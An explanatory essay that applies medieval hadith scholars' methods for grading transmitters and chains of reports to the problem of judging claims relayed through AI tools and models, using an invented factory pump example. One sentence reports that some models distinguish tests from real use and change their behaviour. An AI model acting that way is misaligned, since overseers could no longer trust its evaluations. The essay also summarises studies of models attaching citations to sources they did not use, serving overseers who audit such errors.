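# Assessing the reliability of chains of AI-generated and AI-relayed claims

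## What a claim chain is and what an overseer has to judge

A claim chain is the ordered series of sources, tools, models and people through which a claim reached its reader. Gossip, news reports and court testimony travel along such chains. AI systems have made them longer and harder to see, because a sentence in an AI-written answer may have gone through a web page, a search tool and several language models (programs that write text) before anyone reads it. The overseer is the person or automated system that must decide whether to accept the sentence, check it or reject it. More than a thousand years ago, Muslim scholars developed detailed methods for making a similar decision about reports about the Prophet Muhammad that had passed from person to person for generations.

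### A pump, a log and a report

In this invented example, the year-end entry in a factory's maintenance log for a pump records 14 failures in 2025 and notes that two of them happened during tests. A tool extracts the text from a scan of the log, and a language model summarises the extracted text. A second model merges the summary with other material, including a bulletin from the pump's manufacturer and an inspection report from a sister plant. A third model writes the report that an overseer reads, which includes the sentence "The pump failed 14 times in 2025" with a citation to the log.

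A transmitter is any person, tool or model in a claim chain that passes the claim on. A relay, or hop, is one act of receiving a claim and passing it on. There are four relays between the log and the overseer, one by the tool and three by models. A fuller account would start with the technician who wrote the log entry and may have heard about some of the failures from the night shift.

In this example, the number came through intact but the note about tests did not. Other errors were possible at every step. The extraction tool can miss the note if the technician wrote it in the margin. It can also read 14 as 11, or read a smudge after the 4 as a zero. The summarising model can leave out the year, turn 14 failures into "frequent failures", or add that worn seals were the cause, because people writing about pumps often blame them. Merging allows different errors because the text now covers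 more than one pump. The second model can attach the 14 to the sister plant's pump, replace it with a lower figure from the bulletin, or compare it with the sister plant's figure for 2024 and conclude that failures are rising. The third model can turn failures into "production stoppages", and it can cite the log for a sentence that came from the bulletin.

In *Grading the Narrators*, Raja (2026) proposes applying hadith methods to AI systems and counts at least four transmitters behind a single answer from a knowledge base that models maintain. He separates steps that can only lose or corrupt information, such as extraction and shortening, from steps in which a model composes new text. If the tool drops the margin note, no later step can recover it from the tool's output. A model composing new text can repair an earlier error, but it can also add a new one when its stored knowledge overrides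 the document in front of it. Repairs carry a similar risk, because a model that silently changes 140 back to 14 because 140 looks absurd will also wrongly change the record of a pump that really did fail 140 times.

### Three questions

An overseer who reads the sentence about the pump has three separate things to find out:

- Did the claim arrive unaltered? This is a question of fidelity, which means how far a relayed claim still says what it said at its source.
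- Was the source right? The log may be wrong about the pump.
- Is the stated chain the real one? The report cites the log, but the figure may have come from somewhere else.

A claim can have either fidelity or truth without the other. Suppose the pump failed 12 times, but the technician also entered two sensor alarms as failures. The report's figure of 14 then has fidelity, because it matches the technician's record, but it is false. If the tool had misread the 14 as 12, the report would have been correct by luck, even though it didn't match the record.

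The easiest question to overlook is whether the claim actually came through the stated chain. It matters because overseers rely on chains mainly when they don't plan to open every source. They then trust the figure of 14 failures as much as they would trust the log, and if the figure came from the manufacturer's bulletin instead, that trust is misplaced even if the figure is true. Where the third model got the number hardly matters if the overseer opens the log and finds 14 failures there.

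### How a claim gets in without a source

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions are good. Many facts end up stored in those parameters, so a model can name the capital of Peru without looking it up. Researchers call this store of facts parametric memory. Training does not normally record which documents each fact came from.

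In a retrieval step, a search program called the retriever finds documents relevant to the question, and the model drafts its answer with those documents in its input, often with citations. An agent is a model that can take actions as well as write. It runs a search or a program, reads the result and chooses its next step, sometimes many times. Each round can add relays that the reader never sees.

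A model can still draw on its parametric memory when it has retrieved documents to work from. According to *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), it may answer from memory and then add a plausible, or even correct, citation to a document that played no part in producing the answer. In the pump example, the factory's log was not in any model's training data, so the figure of 14 is unlikely to have come from memory. A neighbouring sentence, such as one stating that pumps of this type need new seals every year, is much more likely to have come from memory, and the citation to the log may cover both claims.

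In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often this happens. They replaced a value, such as a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked the same question again. A model that then gave the false value had used the passages, while one that repeated the original value had answered from memory. Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims the test could classify came from memory. The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of those claims, about as often as to claims taken from the passages. The rates depend on the design of the test. When the researchers shifted dates by more than a century, the two models they checked answered from memory more often than when the shift was a few years. The largest model had about 15 billion parameters, which is small compared with the leading systems of 2026.

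Abbas and colleagues also tried the usual automatic citation check, which tests whether the retrieved text supports the claim. It did no better than chance at identifying claims that came from the model's memory. They attribute this to the fact that a model answering from memory selects a passage that agrees with its answer, so agreement doesn't show where the claim came from. That must be right for ordinary use, but it fits their own experiment less well. The model's value had been edited out of the passages, so a competent checker should have noticed the contradiction.

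A true claim can therefore have a false chain, as Khan and Bhuyan (2026) show in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. The model they tested correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode, which mentions neither Ledger nor the film, and asked again. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the plot summary. The citation followed the pasted words for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Other groups had trained three search agents from the same model by rewarding correct answers, and these agents did no better overall. Because the words were planted, these rates don't measure how often citations go wrong when nobody has tampered with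 the documents.

A false chain can also discredit a true claim. In an example from *FACTUM* (2026), a model states a correct fact but cites a document that conflicts with it. A careful reader who checks the citation may well decide that the fact is wrong.

### Reports about the Prophet

A hadith is a report of something the Prophet Muhammad said, did or approved. Muhammad died in 632 and left no official transcript of his words. The historian Jonathan Brown's *Hadith* (2017) explains that Muhammad's Companions, the people who had known him, kept what they had seen and heard in memory or in writing and passed it on, and later generations did the same until scholars compiled the reports in permanent collections. The reports matter because large parts of Islamic law and theology rest on Muhammad's example and not on the text of the Quran. Each hadith consists of a matn, which is its content,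 and an isnad, which is the list of people who transmitted it. In one of Brown's examples, the matn is a single sentence in which a Companion called Jabir recalls that Muhammad bought a camel from him and then let him ride it back to the city. The isnad in front of it names six people, from the man who told the tenth-century collector al-Tabarani back to Jabir.

Reports changed as people passed them on. One widely transmitted hadith threatens hellfire for anyone who misrepresents the Prophet "intentionally". Brown notes that a version from one Companion lacks that word, and without it the threat seems to cover honest mistakes too. Some transmitters knew that they had altered a report. Ibn Uyayna, who died in 811, passed on a hadith listing four misfortunes from which the Prophet sought refuge, but admitted, "I added one, and I do not know which one it is."

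Deliberate forgery was the larger worry. A saying attributed to Muhammad could settle an argument, so many people had a reason to invent one, as Brown (2021) describes in *Authenticating Hadith and the History of Hadith Criticism*. Brown follows Muslim scholars' judgement of what was forged, which modern historians do not always share. When civil war broke out between the caliph Ali and Muawiya, the governor of Syria, both sides circulated forged hadiths against each other. The problem grew after Anas ibn Malik, the last major Companion, died in 711, because few people were left who could contradict a forgery from their own knowledge. Sects and schools of law forged hadiths to support their positions, and street storytellers attributed older Jewish, Christian and Persian lore to the Prophet. Some forgers had pious motives. A man known as Abu Isma invented hadiths on the merits of chapters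 of the Quran because he thought people were spending too much time on law and biography.

Scholars responded by asking for names. Ibn Sirin, who died in 729, recalled that people began to demand isnads only after civil strife broke out. In the same paper, published by the Yaqeen Institute, Brown explains that a critic started with an unverified claim and the person who had just told it to him, then worked back one link at a time. Modern readers tend to picture the isnad running forward, from the Prophet to a book. Naming the links did not prove a report authentic, since people could forge an isnad as easily as a saying. Brown describes a notebook of invented hadiths in praise of reason that three later men took over in turn, each supplying new isnads, so that a reader could find four sets of chains for the same forgeries.

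### Narrators and models

The overseer of the pump report is in much the same position as that critic. The claim reaches the overseer through a chain, from a transmitter that did not witness the event, and its plausibility is a poor guide to what happened to it on the way. Ibn Uyayna's extra misfortune resembles the worn seals in the summary, and the stolen notebook raises the same doubt as a citation that a model attached afterwards. Raja also finds a parallel for his two kinds of step. Hadith scholars distinguished passing on the exact words from passing on the meaning, and often held the second to a stricter standard because the transmitter's own understanding then became part of the chain.

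The likeness has limits, and some of them favour the overseer. The log usually still exists, so the overseer can open it, whereas hadith critics could not go back and listen to Muhammad. Nor could they question a dead narrator, so they had to judge him from the reports he left behind. An engineer can give the summarising model the same log entry a thousand times and count the errors. A better test is to change the entry and see whether the summary changes with it, as Abbas and colleagues did with their false dates. Hadith scholars could not run this test because they had no way to alter what Anas had heard and then listen to him again.

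An overseer can test a model at will, but the tests are less informative than they seem. Raja points out that outputs vary from run to run even at the setting meant to remove randomness, so a rerun helps to estimate the error rate but does not recreate the run that produced the claim. A company that hosts a model can also change it without changing its version name, so the overseer may be testing a different transmitter from the one in the chain. And according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, some models can distinguish tests from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly. Human narrators could also behave better in front of a critic, but the critic could ask their neighbours how they usually behaved.

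The other main difference is that hadith scholars graded narrators on character as well as accuracy, and a model has no life from which to judge its character. Raja calls models "stochastic artifacts" and treats their integrity as an engineering matter, for instance whether a tool stops instructions hidden in a web page from taking control of the model that reads it. If a man had been scrupulous for forty years, a critic had some reason to trust his report on an unfamiliar subject. An overseer loses this inference with a model, because its error rate can shift with the subject, the wording of the request or the amount of other text in front of it. A good record on pump logs is weak evidence of how well it summarizes contracts. The loss may be smaller than it looks, since by Brown's account early critics gave accuracy far more weight than character.

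Narrators were also separate people, whereas the three models in the pump example may be one model that the factory's software called three times. That model would have the same memory and miss the same kinds of errors at every relay.

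## How hadith scholars graded transmitters and found gaps in chains

In his paper for the Yaqeen Institute, Brown dates the full procedure for grading narrators to the mid-eighth century, in the generation of Malik ibn Anas in Medina and Shu'ba ibn al-Hajjaj in Basra. Earlier scholars had questioned particular reports, but Malik's generation required an isnad and examined its narrators by agreed conventions. Critics refined the method over the next two centuries. In the 1230s Ibn al-Salah, a teacher in Damascus, dictated a manual of 65 chapters that became the model for later textbooks. Such manuals make the method look more uniform than it was, because early critics often ignored rules that later theorists ascribed to them.

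### Why critics asked for names

Islamic Origins, a website on early Islamic history, describes rationalist theologians in Iraq at the time who wanted a hadith to have come through a very large number of people, or to agree with the Quran, common sense and the consensus of the community. The critics instead compared transmissions to find out which narrators to trust. The jurist al-Shafi'i, who died in 820, explained why a narrator's truthfulness mattered. He argued that unless a report is impossible or better evidence contradicts it, the only way to judge whether it is true is to ask whether the person transmitting it is truthful. For example, people bought camels every day, so nothing in Jabir's story about the camel shows whether the sale really happened.

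Asking who had transmitted a saying was enough to keep out a good deal of false material. Brown imagines new converts in the Iraqi city of Kufa repeating Christian or Zoroastrian lore as a saying of the Prophet. If a collector asked where they had heard it, they would have no answer, and the collector would leave it out. Ibn al-Mubarak, a scholar who died in 797, said that without the isnad, or chain of transmitters, "whoever wanted could say whatever they wanted." Forgers could invent isnads too, so critics also had to examine the people named in them.

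A visitor once asked Ibn al-Mubarak about a hadith that recommends praying and fasting on behalf of one's parents. The visitor had it from Shihab ibn Khirash, who had it from al-Hajjaj ibn Dinar, who had introduced it only with "The Messenger of God said." Ibn al-Mubarak called both men reliable, but said that between al-Hajjaj and the Prophet lay deserts in which riding animals would perish. The chain failed because al-Hajjaj had lived far too late to hear the Prophet and had not named anyone in between.

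### Accuracy before character

A narrator had to be upright in character, belief and piety, and had to transmit reports accurately. To measure accuracy, a critic collected everything the narrator had transmitted, sorted it by teacher, and checked whether each teacher's other students had transmitted the same reports.

Suppose a narrator passed on 200 reports from one teacher. If the teacher's other students also transmitted 185 of them, the narrator was probably repeating what the teacher had taught. If they transmitted only 40, he had probably misremembered, mixed up his teachers or made things up. Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj, who compiled one of the two most respected Sunni hadith collections in the ninth century, described weak narrators as people whose reports rarely or never agreed with those of narrators known for good memories and good character.

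This comparison measures how faithfully a report was passed on at a single relay. If seven students agreed, the critic learned what their teacher had told them, but the teacher could still have been wrong. To check the teacher, the critic had to make the same comparison a generation earlier, between the teacher and his own fellow students.

The work took an exceptional memory, though collections that arranged hadiths by narrator made it easier. Critics also had to judge how much agreement to expect. Abdallah ibn Salih, secretary to the Egyptian scholar Layth ibn Sa'd, transmitted reports from Layth that Layth's other students did not know. When someone asked Abu Hatim al-Razi, a critic from Rayy, near modern Tehran, to fault Abdallah for this, Abu Hatim answered sarcastically that the questioner had picked the person closest to Layth, who had travelled with him and spent long periods alone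 with him.

If a narrator's teacher was still alive, a critic could check a report by asking the teacher. Al-Hasan ibn Umara told people, on the authority of his teacher al-Hakam, that the Prophet had prayed over the Muslims who died at the battle of Uhud. When Shu'ba asked about this, al-Hakam said the Prophet had not. Critics also listened to a narrator's reports again after some years to look for changes. Some altered the wording of a hadith to see whether the narrator would notice, and told him afterwards.

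Critics did not expect transmitters to be perfect. Darul Tahqiq's *The Science of al-Jarh wa al-Ta‘dīl* describes an early classification by Ibn Mahdi, another Basran critic, who died in 814. He distinguished undisputed experts, people who made mistakes but were mostly right, and people who were mostly wrong, and he abandoned only the last group. If critics also dropped everyone who made mistakes, he said, "all the people's hadiths would disappear." He accepted some error in return for coverage, the share of claims that a grading system lets through. Shu'ba, however, rejected any narrator who stood by a report after others had agreed that it was a mistake.

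Hadith critics did not treat piety as a substitute for accuracy. Yahya al-Qattan, who studied with the first great critics and died in 813, remarked that good people were never more untruthful than in hadith. Muslim explained that they spoke falsehoods without intending to lie. Bad conduct did not necessarily disqualify a narrator either. Critics went on accepting Ismail ibn Ulayya's hadiths even after he once got so drunk that he had to go home on a donkey.

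Hadith scholars also accepted transmitters whose beliefs they considered heretical. Ibn Hibban, a tenth-century critic, thought scholars agreed that they could use a heretic's hadiths unless the heretic was an extremist or tried to convert others. The leading collectors of the previous century had not followed this rule. Al-Bukhari, whose collection Sunnis respect even more than Muslim's, included two hadiths from Imran ibn Hittan, an extreme member of the Kharijite sect. Muslim included a hadith saying that only believers love Ali and only hypocrites hate him, and one of its transmitters was Adi ibn Thabit, a known Shiite. Shiites hold that Ali was the Prophet's rightful successor, so Adi had an obvious interest in the content.

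Brown's explanation is that the critics had little interest in a man's beliefs if he consistently passed on what he had heard. One of them, Ibn Ma'in, said of another Shiite that he "would rather fall from the sky than misrepresent half a word." A less flattering explanation is that the critics needed such people, knowing that few hadiths would have reached them otherwise. The ninth-century biographer Ibn Sa'd wrote that scholars took down the hadiths of a staunch Shiite called Khalid al-Qatwani "out of necessity". It is hard to tell how far the critics overlooked belief on principle and how far they did so out of need.

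Hadith critics did not overlook lying about the Prophet. Sulayman al-Shadhakuni, who died in the late 840s, was reputed to have the best memory for hadith of his time, but he altered hadiths to suit the occasion, and critics excluded him altogether. When he told a gathering that he knew a hadith from Rayy that the city's expert, Abu Zur'a, did not know, people assumed that he had made it up on the spot. His accuracy did not make up for his dishonesty, because when only one person transmitted a report, critics could not check it against the versions of fellow students and had to rely on the narrator's honesty. Al-Shadhakuni's good memory probably made him more dangerous, since he knew which isnads would sound right.

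### The grades and their uses

Critics had to know who a narrator was before they could grade him. By the middle of the ninth century, they required two well-known transmitters to have identified him and narrated from him. Otherwise they dismissed him as unknown and treated the report as unreliable. An isnad that ran through "a group of people in Medina" failed at once. Under the same rule, a claim that an AI system attributes to "online sources" would also fail.

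Early critics used their own terms for the grades, and some changed their usage over time. Abu Hatim's son, Ibn Abi Hatim (d. 938), listed the terms that had become standard and stated how scholars could use the hadiths of narrators at each level. The English terms here are Brown's.

| Grade | Arabic term | Permitted use of the narrator's hadiths |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | *thiqa* | Proof in legal argument, without hesitation |
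| Sincere | *saduq* | Proof, if other evidence supports them |
| Venerable | *shaykh* | Identifying corroboration, depending on their strength |
| Righteous | *salih* | Identifying corroboration, depending on their strength |
| Lenient on hadith | *layyin* | Identifying corroboration |
| Not strong | *laysa bi-qawi* | Identifying corroboration |
| Weak | *da'if* | Supporting other reports, never alone |
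| Liar, abandoned | *kadhdhab*, *matruk* | None |

Corroboration is support from another chain that carries the same claim. Critics accepted a report without it only if the narrator was graded "reliable," and they ruled a report out as corroboration only if the narrator was graded a liar. The six grades in between sorted reports by how much corroboration they needed or could provide. Most of the scale thus covers reports that a critic would neither accept on their own nor discard, and an overseer can expect many AI-written claims to fall there too. The fourth grade, "righteous," marks a narrator whose hadiths could not serve as proof, even though the word sounds like high praise.

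These grades applied to individual transmitters. Under the weakest-link rule, a chain's grade could be no higher than that of its least reliable transmitter, so five excellent narrators could not make a report reliable if a liar had also transmitted it. Corroboration could still raise the grade of a chain whose weakest member was merely careless.

Critics often graded a narrator's reliability in transmitting from particular teachers. Al-Isma'ili, a tenth-century scholar, used this to explain why a critic might praise a man in one place and fault him in another. A student could have careful notes from one teacher and hazy memories of what another taught. A single grade for a model hides similar differences. The summarising model in the pump example might deserve a high grade on typed logs and a low one on scanned tables.

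Critics also disagreed about narrators. Malik and several later critics considered Ibn Ishaq (d. 767), who wrote the most famous biography of the Prophet, highly unreliable because he accepted material from questionable narrators and from Christians and Jews. Shu'ba considered him impeccable. Later scholars handled such conflicts with the rule that criticism overrides approval if the critic gives a reason. Ibn al-Salah defended this rule by arguing that someone who approves a narrator describes what is visible, while the critic may know of a hidden fault. Requiring a reason also made it harder to ruin a narrator's reputation out of spite. Scholars did not accept men with a personal feud as fair critics of each other, and the feud between Malik and Ibn Ishaq was well documented.

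Later scholars in effect graded the critics too. Abu Hatim was so strict that he rated even al-Shafi'i only "sincere". Al-Juzajani vehemently disliked Shiism, so scholars assumed he was exaggerating when he rejected someone as a heretical Shiite. If he approved of a man, they could be sure the man had no Shiite leanings. Ibn Adi, who died in the 970s, preferred to go back to the reports. He often overturned an earlier critic's disapproval by noting that he had found nothing uncorroborated among the narrator's hadiths. He could do this for narrators who had died long before because their grades rested mainly on the reports they had transmitted. Critics' dictionaries of weak narrators also quoted some of the offending reports, so later readers could see what the verdict was based on.

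### Contiguity and the wording of the links

These grades were not enough if the isnad left out a transmitter. A chain is contiguous when each transmitter received the report directly from the person named as their source. If it is not contiguous, someone unnamed also passed the report along, and critics could not grade a person they could not identify. They called such a chain broken and treated it as unreliable.

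Hadith scholars checked dates and places first. A critic tried to identify everyone a narrator had heard hadiths from, compared each teacher's date of death with the narrator's age, and asked whether the two had ever been in the same place. If a narrator claimed to have studied with a scholar who had since died, the critic could ask when and where they had met, because a liar might name a year after the scholar's death.

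Critics also looked at the words a transmitter used to say how he had received a hadith. "He narrated to us" often meant that the teacher had read his hadiths aloud, and "he reported to us" that the student had read them back to him. If the transmitter was not a known liar, a critic could accept either phrase, or "I heard from", as a statement of direct transmission. "According to" did not establish direct transmission, since people used it both for what they had heard directly and for what they had not. By the middle of the eighth century, transmitters took these distinctions seriously. When the jurist al-Awza'i gave a student a book of hadiths, the student asked whether he could now say that al-Awza'i had "narrated" them to him. Al-Awza'i told him to use that word only for what he had narrated directly, and to write "al-Awza'i said" or "according to al-Awza'i" for hadiths from the book.

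Scholars disagreed about whether hearing a teacher read was more accurate than reading to him, but they put both well above any form of transmission in which nobody read aloud. They considered the link tenuous when a student only received a book to copy or a general permission to transmit, and they had no confidence in a book that someone had merely found, with no transmission from the teacher. This was partly because early Arabic writing often left out the dots that distinguish one letter from another, so a reader who had never heard the text could easily misread it. The ranking does not carry over well to AI systems. A file that one program copies exactly to another is about as faithful as a relay can be, and errors usually get in when a model retells the content.

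Many isnads had only "according to" between two names. Muslim argued that a critic should take the phrase to mean direct transmission if the two people had lived at the same time and were likely to have met. Other scholars, including Ibn Abd al-Barr and al-Khatib al-Baghdadi in the eleventh century, required proof that they had met at least once. Both sides said the great critics of the past had agreed with them.

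Muslim attacked the stricter view with the example of Hisham ibn Urwa, who had certainly heard many hadiths from his father. In one report, Aisha recalls putting scent on the Prophet, her husband, for the pilgrimage. Several of Hisham's students transmitted it with the chain "Hisham, according to his father, according to Aisha." Hisham told other students that he had heard the report from his brother Uthman, who had it from their father, so those students' chains include Uthman. Showing that two people met doesn't prove that one heard a particular report from the other. Muslim argued that anyone who distrusts "according to" because it may hide a gap must demand an explicit statement of hearing at every link, even between father and son. That would mean throwing out hadiths that every expert accepted. He added that earlier critics had checked for direct hearing only when a narrator was known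 for hiding his sources.

The example is as much a problem for Muslim's own rule as for his opponents'. If a son who had learned from his father for years could leave out a link, the likelihood that two people met is even weaker evidence that no link is missing. His argument better supports the practice he ascribes to the earlier critics, which was to look at the habits of the particular narrator. An overseer has the same difficulty with a record of what an AI system did. Like proof that two narrators met, a record that the third model opened the maintenance log shows contact with the source, but not that the sentence about replacing the seals came from it.

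### Hidden and missing links

The earlier critics worried about tadlis, wording that hides an intermediate transmitter so that a report seems to come directly from a better source. A narrator who had a hadith from a classmate would say "the teacher said", which might well be true, and let his listeners assume that he had heard the teacher himself. Some narrators did this because the classmate was unreliable or held beliefs that Sunnis rejected. Others had more ordinary reasons, as in Brown's example of a student who leaves a lecture to relieve himself, gets the hadiths he missed from a classmate, and later omits the classmate's name. Very few transmitters avoided tadlis entirely, and only Shu'ba had a reputation for never doing it.

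Leaving out a source's name was too common for critics to treat it as lying. Instead, they tried to learn whom each narrator tended to omit, sometimes by questioning him. Ibn Uyayna omitted only reliable people, so critics trusted him even when a name was missing. Ibn Ishaq often omitted weak narrators, so critics relied on him only where he said he had received a report directly. Shu'ba checked the reports of his teacher Qatada one by one and concluded that Qatada had heard only three hadiths from his own teacher, Abu al-Aliya. Anything else Qatada transmitted from Abu al-Aliya must have come through an unnamed person.

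A narrator who claimed to have heard a hadith directly when he had not went beyond tadlis. Hisham Abu al-Miqdam at first said that a man called Yahya had told him a hadith from Muhammad ibn Ka'b. Later he claimed to have heard it from Muhammad ibn Ka'b himself. A scholar called Affan had the earlier version in his notes and said this hadith had been Hisham's undoing. Without those notes, the later chain would have looked shorter and better than the true one. AI systems can produce the same effect with no intention to deceive. If the third model in the pump example was given only the second model's text but cites the log, the reader will assume the third model read the log.

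Some isnads openly left out a link. When a Successor, a member of the generation after the Companions, said "the Prophet said", everyone knew that at least one person was missing. Scholars called such a report mursal. In the early period, scholars often left out links when informally discussing a point of law, which became a problem when others wrote their remarks down. If only a Companion was missing, there was little to worry about, since critics did not grade Companions. But the Successor might have heard the report from another Successor, whose identity and reliability were unknown.

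Critics almost always rejected mursal reports, but they made exceptions for Successors whose habits they knew. Al-Shafi'i accepted those of Sa'id ibn al-Musayyab because the person Sa'id left out was his father-in-law, Abu Hurayra, whom al-Shafi'i considered the most knowledgeable Companion on hadith. Expertise alone was not enough for an exception. Al-Zuhri's opinions greatly influenced later critics, but they agreed that his mursal reports were too unreliable to use.

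The mursal reports of al-Hasan al-Basri, a famous preacher who died in 728, divided critics. Ibn Sirin, who knew him, said that al-Hasan took hadiths from anybody and that his incomplete chains were worthless. Al-Qattan later said he had studied all of these reports and found versions with full isnads for all but two. Both could be right, since Ibn Sirin was describing how al-Hasan chose his sources and al-Qattan what other people had transmitted. A full isnad found later shows that the report also circulated by another route, but it does not identify who told al-Hasan, and someone may have supplied it to fill the gap. Al-Qattan's result is still good evidence that al-Hasan seldom repeated something unknown to everyone else. Similarly, an overseer who finds a document that supports an uncited sentence in an AI-written report learns that the claim appears elsewhere, but not where the AI got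 it.

### Exact words and meaning

Even in an unbroken chain of good narrators, the wording could change. Ibn Sirin insisted on repeating a hadith letter for letter, while al-Hasan was content to convey its meaning. Al-Shafi'i warned that a narrator who paraphrases without understanding which changes affect the meaning may unknowingly turn something lawful into something forbidden. He therefore wanted a narrator either to have that understanding or to repeat the exact words.

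Ibn al-Salah's manual reports no disagreement that a narrator who lacks the knowledge to judge a paraphrase must transmit the exact words. Scholars disagreed about narrators who have that knowledge. Like most scholars, Ibn al-Salah allowed them to paraphrase if they were certain they had kept the meaning, and he pointed out that the Companions had often told the same event in different words. He advised narrators who paraphrased to add a phrase such as "or as he said", so that listeners would know the wording was not exact.

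He did not extend this permission to written books. He argued that scholars had allowed paraphrase because exact words are hard to remember, and that this difficulty does not arise when the words are on paper. His argument applies with some force to a language model that has a document in its input. The summarising model could copy "14 failures, two of them during tests" from the extracted text, so it does not need to write "frequent failures". A summary has to be shorter than its source, which requires some rewording. But a system can copy figures, dates and qualifications exactly and mark the rest as paraphrase, as Ibn al-Salah's narrators did with "or as he said".

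### Where the grading stopped

Critics exempted the Companions from grading. By about 900, Sunni scholars held that every Companion was upright, and they came to define a Companion as anyone who had seen the Prophet, even for a moment, as a believer and had died a Muslim. Abu Zur'a called anyone who criticised a Companion a heretic. Later scholars stated the claim more carefully. Ibn Taymiyya (d. 1328) conceded that one Companion had lied and another was a known drunkard, but maintained that none had ever lied about the Prophet.

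The exemption had a religious basis. Scholars cited verses of the Quran and hadiths that praise the first Muslims, and Sunni Islam rests on the belief that the Companions passed on the Prophet's teaching faithfully. Brown adds a practical reason: the early critics had no real way to judge a Companion's character or accuracy. Al-Zuhri, the earliest of them, had met only the youngest Companions, and Malik and Shu'ba had direct experience only of the Successors. This reason is less convincing for accuracy, because critics graded many narrators they had never met by comparing their reports, and they could have compared the Companions' reports too. The results would have been harder to interpret, though, since two Companions had often witnessed different events, and a report known from only one of them would have proved little.

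Fewer people benefited than the definition suggests. Ibn Hajar, a fifteenth-century scholar, listed about 12,300 Companions in his biographical dictionary, but the six main Sunni collections contain hadiths from only 962. Critics took the first relay from those 962 on trust and scrutinized their memory no more than their honesty. The overseer of the pump report would do the same if he graded the extraction tool and all three models but never asked how carefully the technician had counted.

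## How hadith scholars used corroboration, content and signs of forgery

A report could be false even if every narrator in its isnad was excellent. Brown points out in his Yaqeen Institute paper that a forger could attach a respected narrator's isnad to a saying he had made up. Grading the narrators would not catch him, because the people he named had good records and had nothing to do with the saying. Critics therefore looked for corroboration of the report itself. They sometimes judged its content too, although they seldom admitted it.

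Al-Hakim, a scholar from Nishapur who died in 1014, neglected this step. He published thousands of hadiths that he said met the standards of al-Bukhari and Muslim, because their isnads contained only narrators whom those two had used, or similar ones. A fourteenth-century critic whom Brown cites found that al-Hakim had checked neither corroboration nor contiguity. Al-Dhahabi, another critic of that century, accepted only half of the collection as authentic. Missing corroboration can't explain all of the failures, since al-Hakim hadn't checked contiguity either.

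### Parallels and witnesses

If two students report the same saying from the same teacher, each report is a parallel (*mutaba'a*) to the other. A witness (*shahid*) is a version from a different Companion, or a report that the Prophet said something similar on another occasion. Its wording can differ as long as the meaning is the same. A parallel makes it more likely that the teacher taught the saying, whereas a witness makes it more likely that the Prophet expressed the idea.

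In one hadith, a man asks the Prophet whether to tie up his camel or leave it loose and trust in God. The Prophet tells him to tie it up and trust in God. Yahya al-Qattan rejected the version that named Anas as its source. Al-Tirmidhi (d. 892), who compiled one of the six main Sunni collections, agreed that the attribution to Anas had no basis, but he noted a similar report from another Companion, Amr ibn Umayya, so rejecting the chain through Anas did not mean rejecting the saying.

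In the pump example, a second summary of the extracted text would be a parallel, and a storeroom record of parts issued for 14 repairs would be a witness. The second summary could show that the first model had read its input correctly, but if the extraction tool had misread the scan, both summaries would contain the same wrong number.

### Ibn Hibban's search

Ibn Hibban explained how to look for corroboration with a report that Hammad ibn Salama transmitted from Ayyub al-Sakhtiyani. Ayyub had it from Ibn Sirin, who had it from the Companion Abu Hurayra, who had it from the Prophet. None of Ayyub's other students transmitted it. Ibn Hibban told the critic not to blame Hammad yet, but to ask these questions in order:

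1. Did Hammad's students in general transmit the report from him, or only one of them? If they generally did, Hammad really transmitted it. Even a weak narrator's version helps here, because it adds to the one the critic already has.
2. Did any reliable narrator other than Ayyub transmit it from Ibn Sirin? If so, the report has some basis.
3. If not, did any reliable narrator other than Ibn Sirin transmit it from Abu Hurayra? If so, the report has some basis.
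4. If not, did anyone other than Abu Hurayra transmit it from the Prophet? If so, the report has some basis.

If the last three answers were all no, and the report also contradicted what the men in the chain were known for transmitting, Ibn Hibban concluded that its sole transmitter had forged it.

Asking the first question keeps Hammad from being blamed for something that one of his students invented. The other questions can support the report without showing that Hammad transmitted it correctly. If another student of Ibn Sirin transmitted it, Ibn Sirin probably taught it, but Hammad may still have picked it up elsewhere and credited it to Ayyub out of habit. "Some basis" is thus a modest verdict. For reports with no corroboration at any level, Brown's summary is harsher than Ibn Hibban's own words. Brown writes that such a report is almost certainly baseless, while Ibn Hibban also required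 a contradiction before he called it a forgery.

### When one chain was enough

Critics accepted some uncorroborated reports. For example, only Malik transmitted, from al-Zuhri, who had it from Anas, that the Prophet wore a mail helmet when he entered Mecca at its conquest, and that he ordered the killing of an enemy called Ibn Khatal. Other narrators had confirmed so much of Malik's and al-Zuhri's material that critics trusted them on the rest. Both men had also collected far more hadiths than most people, so they were the most likely to know a rare one. Critics called such a report "authentic rare" (*sahih gharib*).

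They were less generous to Nasih al-Ajami, who alone transmitted a saying that teaching one's child good manners is better than giving a bushel to charity. Neither Nasih nor the man he named as his source was consistently reliable, so critics called the report *munkar*, or "unacceptable". Muslim used the same word when a little-known narrator claimed to have a hadith from al-Zuhri that al-Zuhri's respected students did not recognise. Because there were so many of these students, their not knowing the hadith was strong evidence against it. However, early critics used *munkar* loosely. It could mean that a report had only one chain, that this version was unreliable although others were sound, or that the report was forged.

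How much other witnesses' silence should count against a report also depends on what the report describes. *How We Know Early Ḥadīth Critics Did Matn Criticism* (Brown, 2008) quotes al-Juzajani's objection to a report that the Prophet used to perform sixteen optional cycles of prayer a day. Al-Juzajani thought that the Prophet's wives and other Companions would have mentioned this, and the figures he had from them were lower. He expected the reply that critics accepted many hadiths from a single person, and answered that only one man might memorise a remark the Prophet made once, but the Prophet would have repeated these prayers regularly.

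By that reasoning, the helmet is a harder case than it looks, since many people must have seen what the Prophet was wearing when he entered Mecca, but perhaps few thought it worth reporting. An overseer can use al-Juzajani's distinction almost unchanged. If an AI-written report states that a carmaker recalled a million vehicles and only one web page mentions it, the lack of newspaper coverage is strong evidence against the claim, but it would be weak evidence against a claim about what one engineer told another.

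### Defects behind a sound chain

The eleventh-century critic al-Khalili warned against calling a hadith authentic merely because its isnad ran through al-Zuhri or another master, since even reliable narrators make mistakes. Critics called such a mistake an *'illa*, a hidden defect. To find one, a critic had to gather every version of the report and work out which were the most reliable, because he could not detect it from a single isnad.

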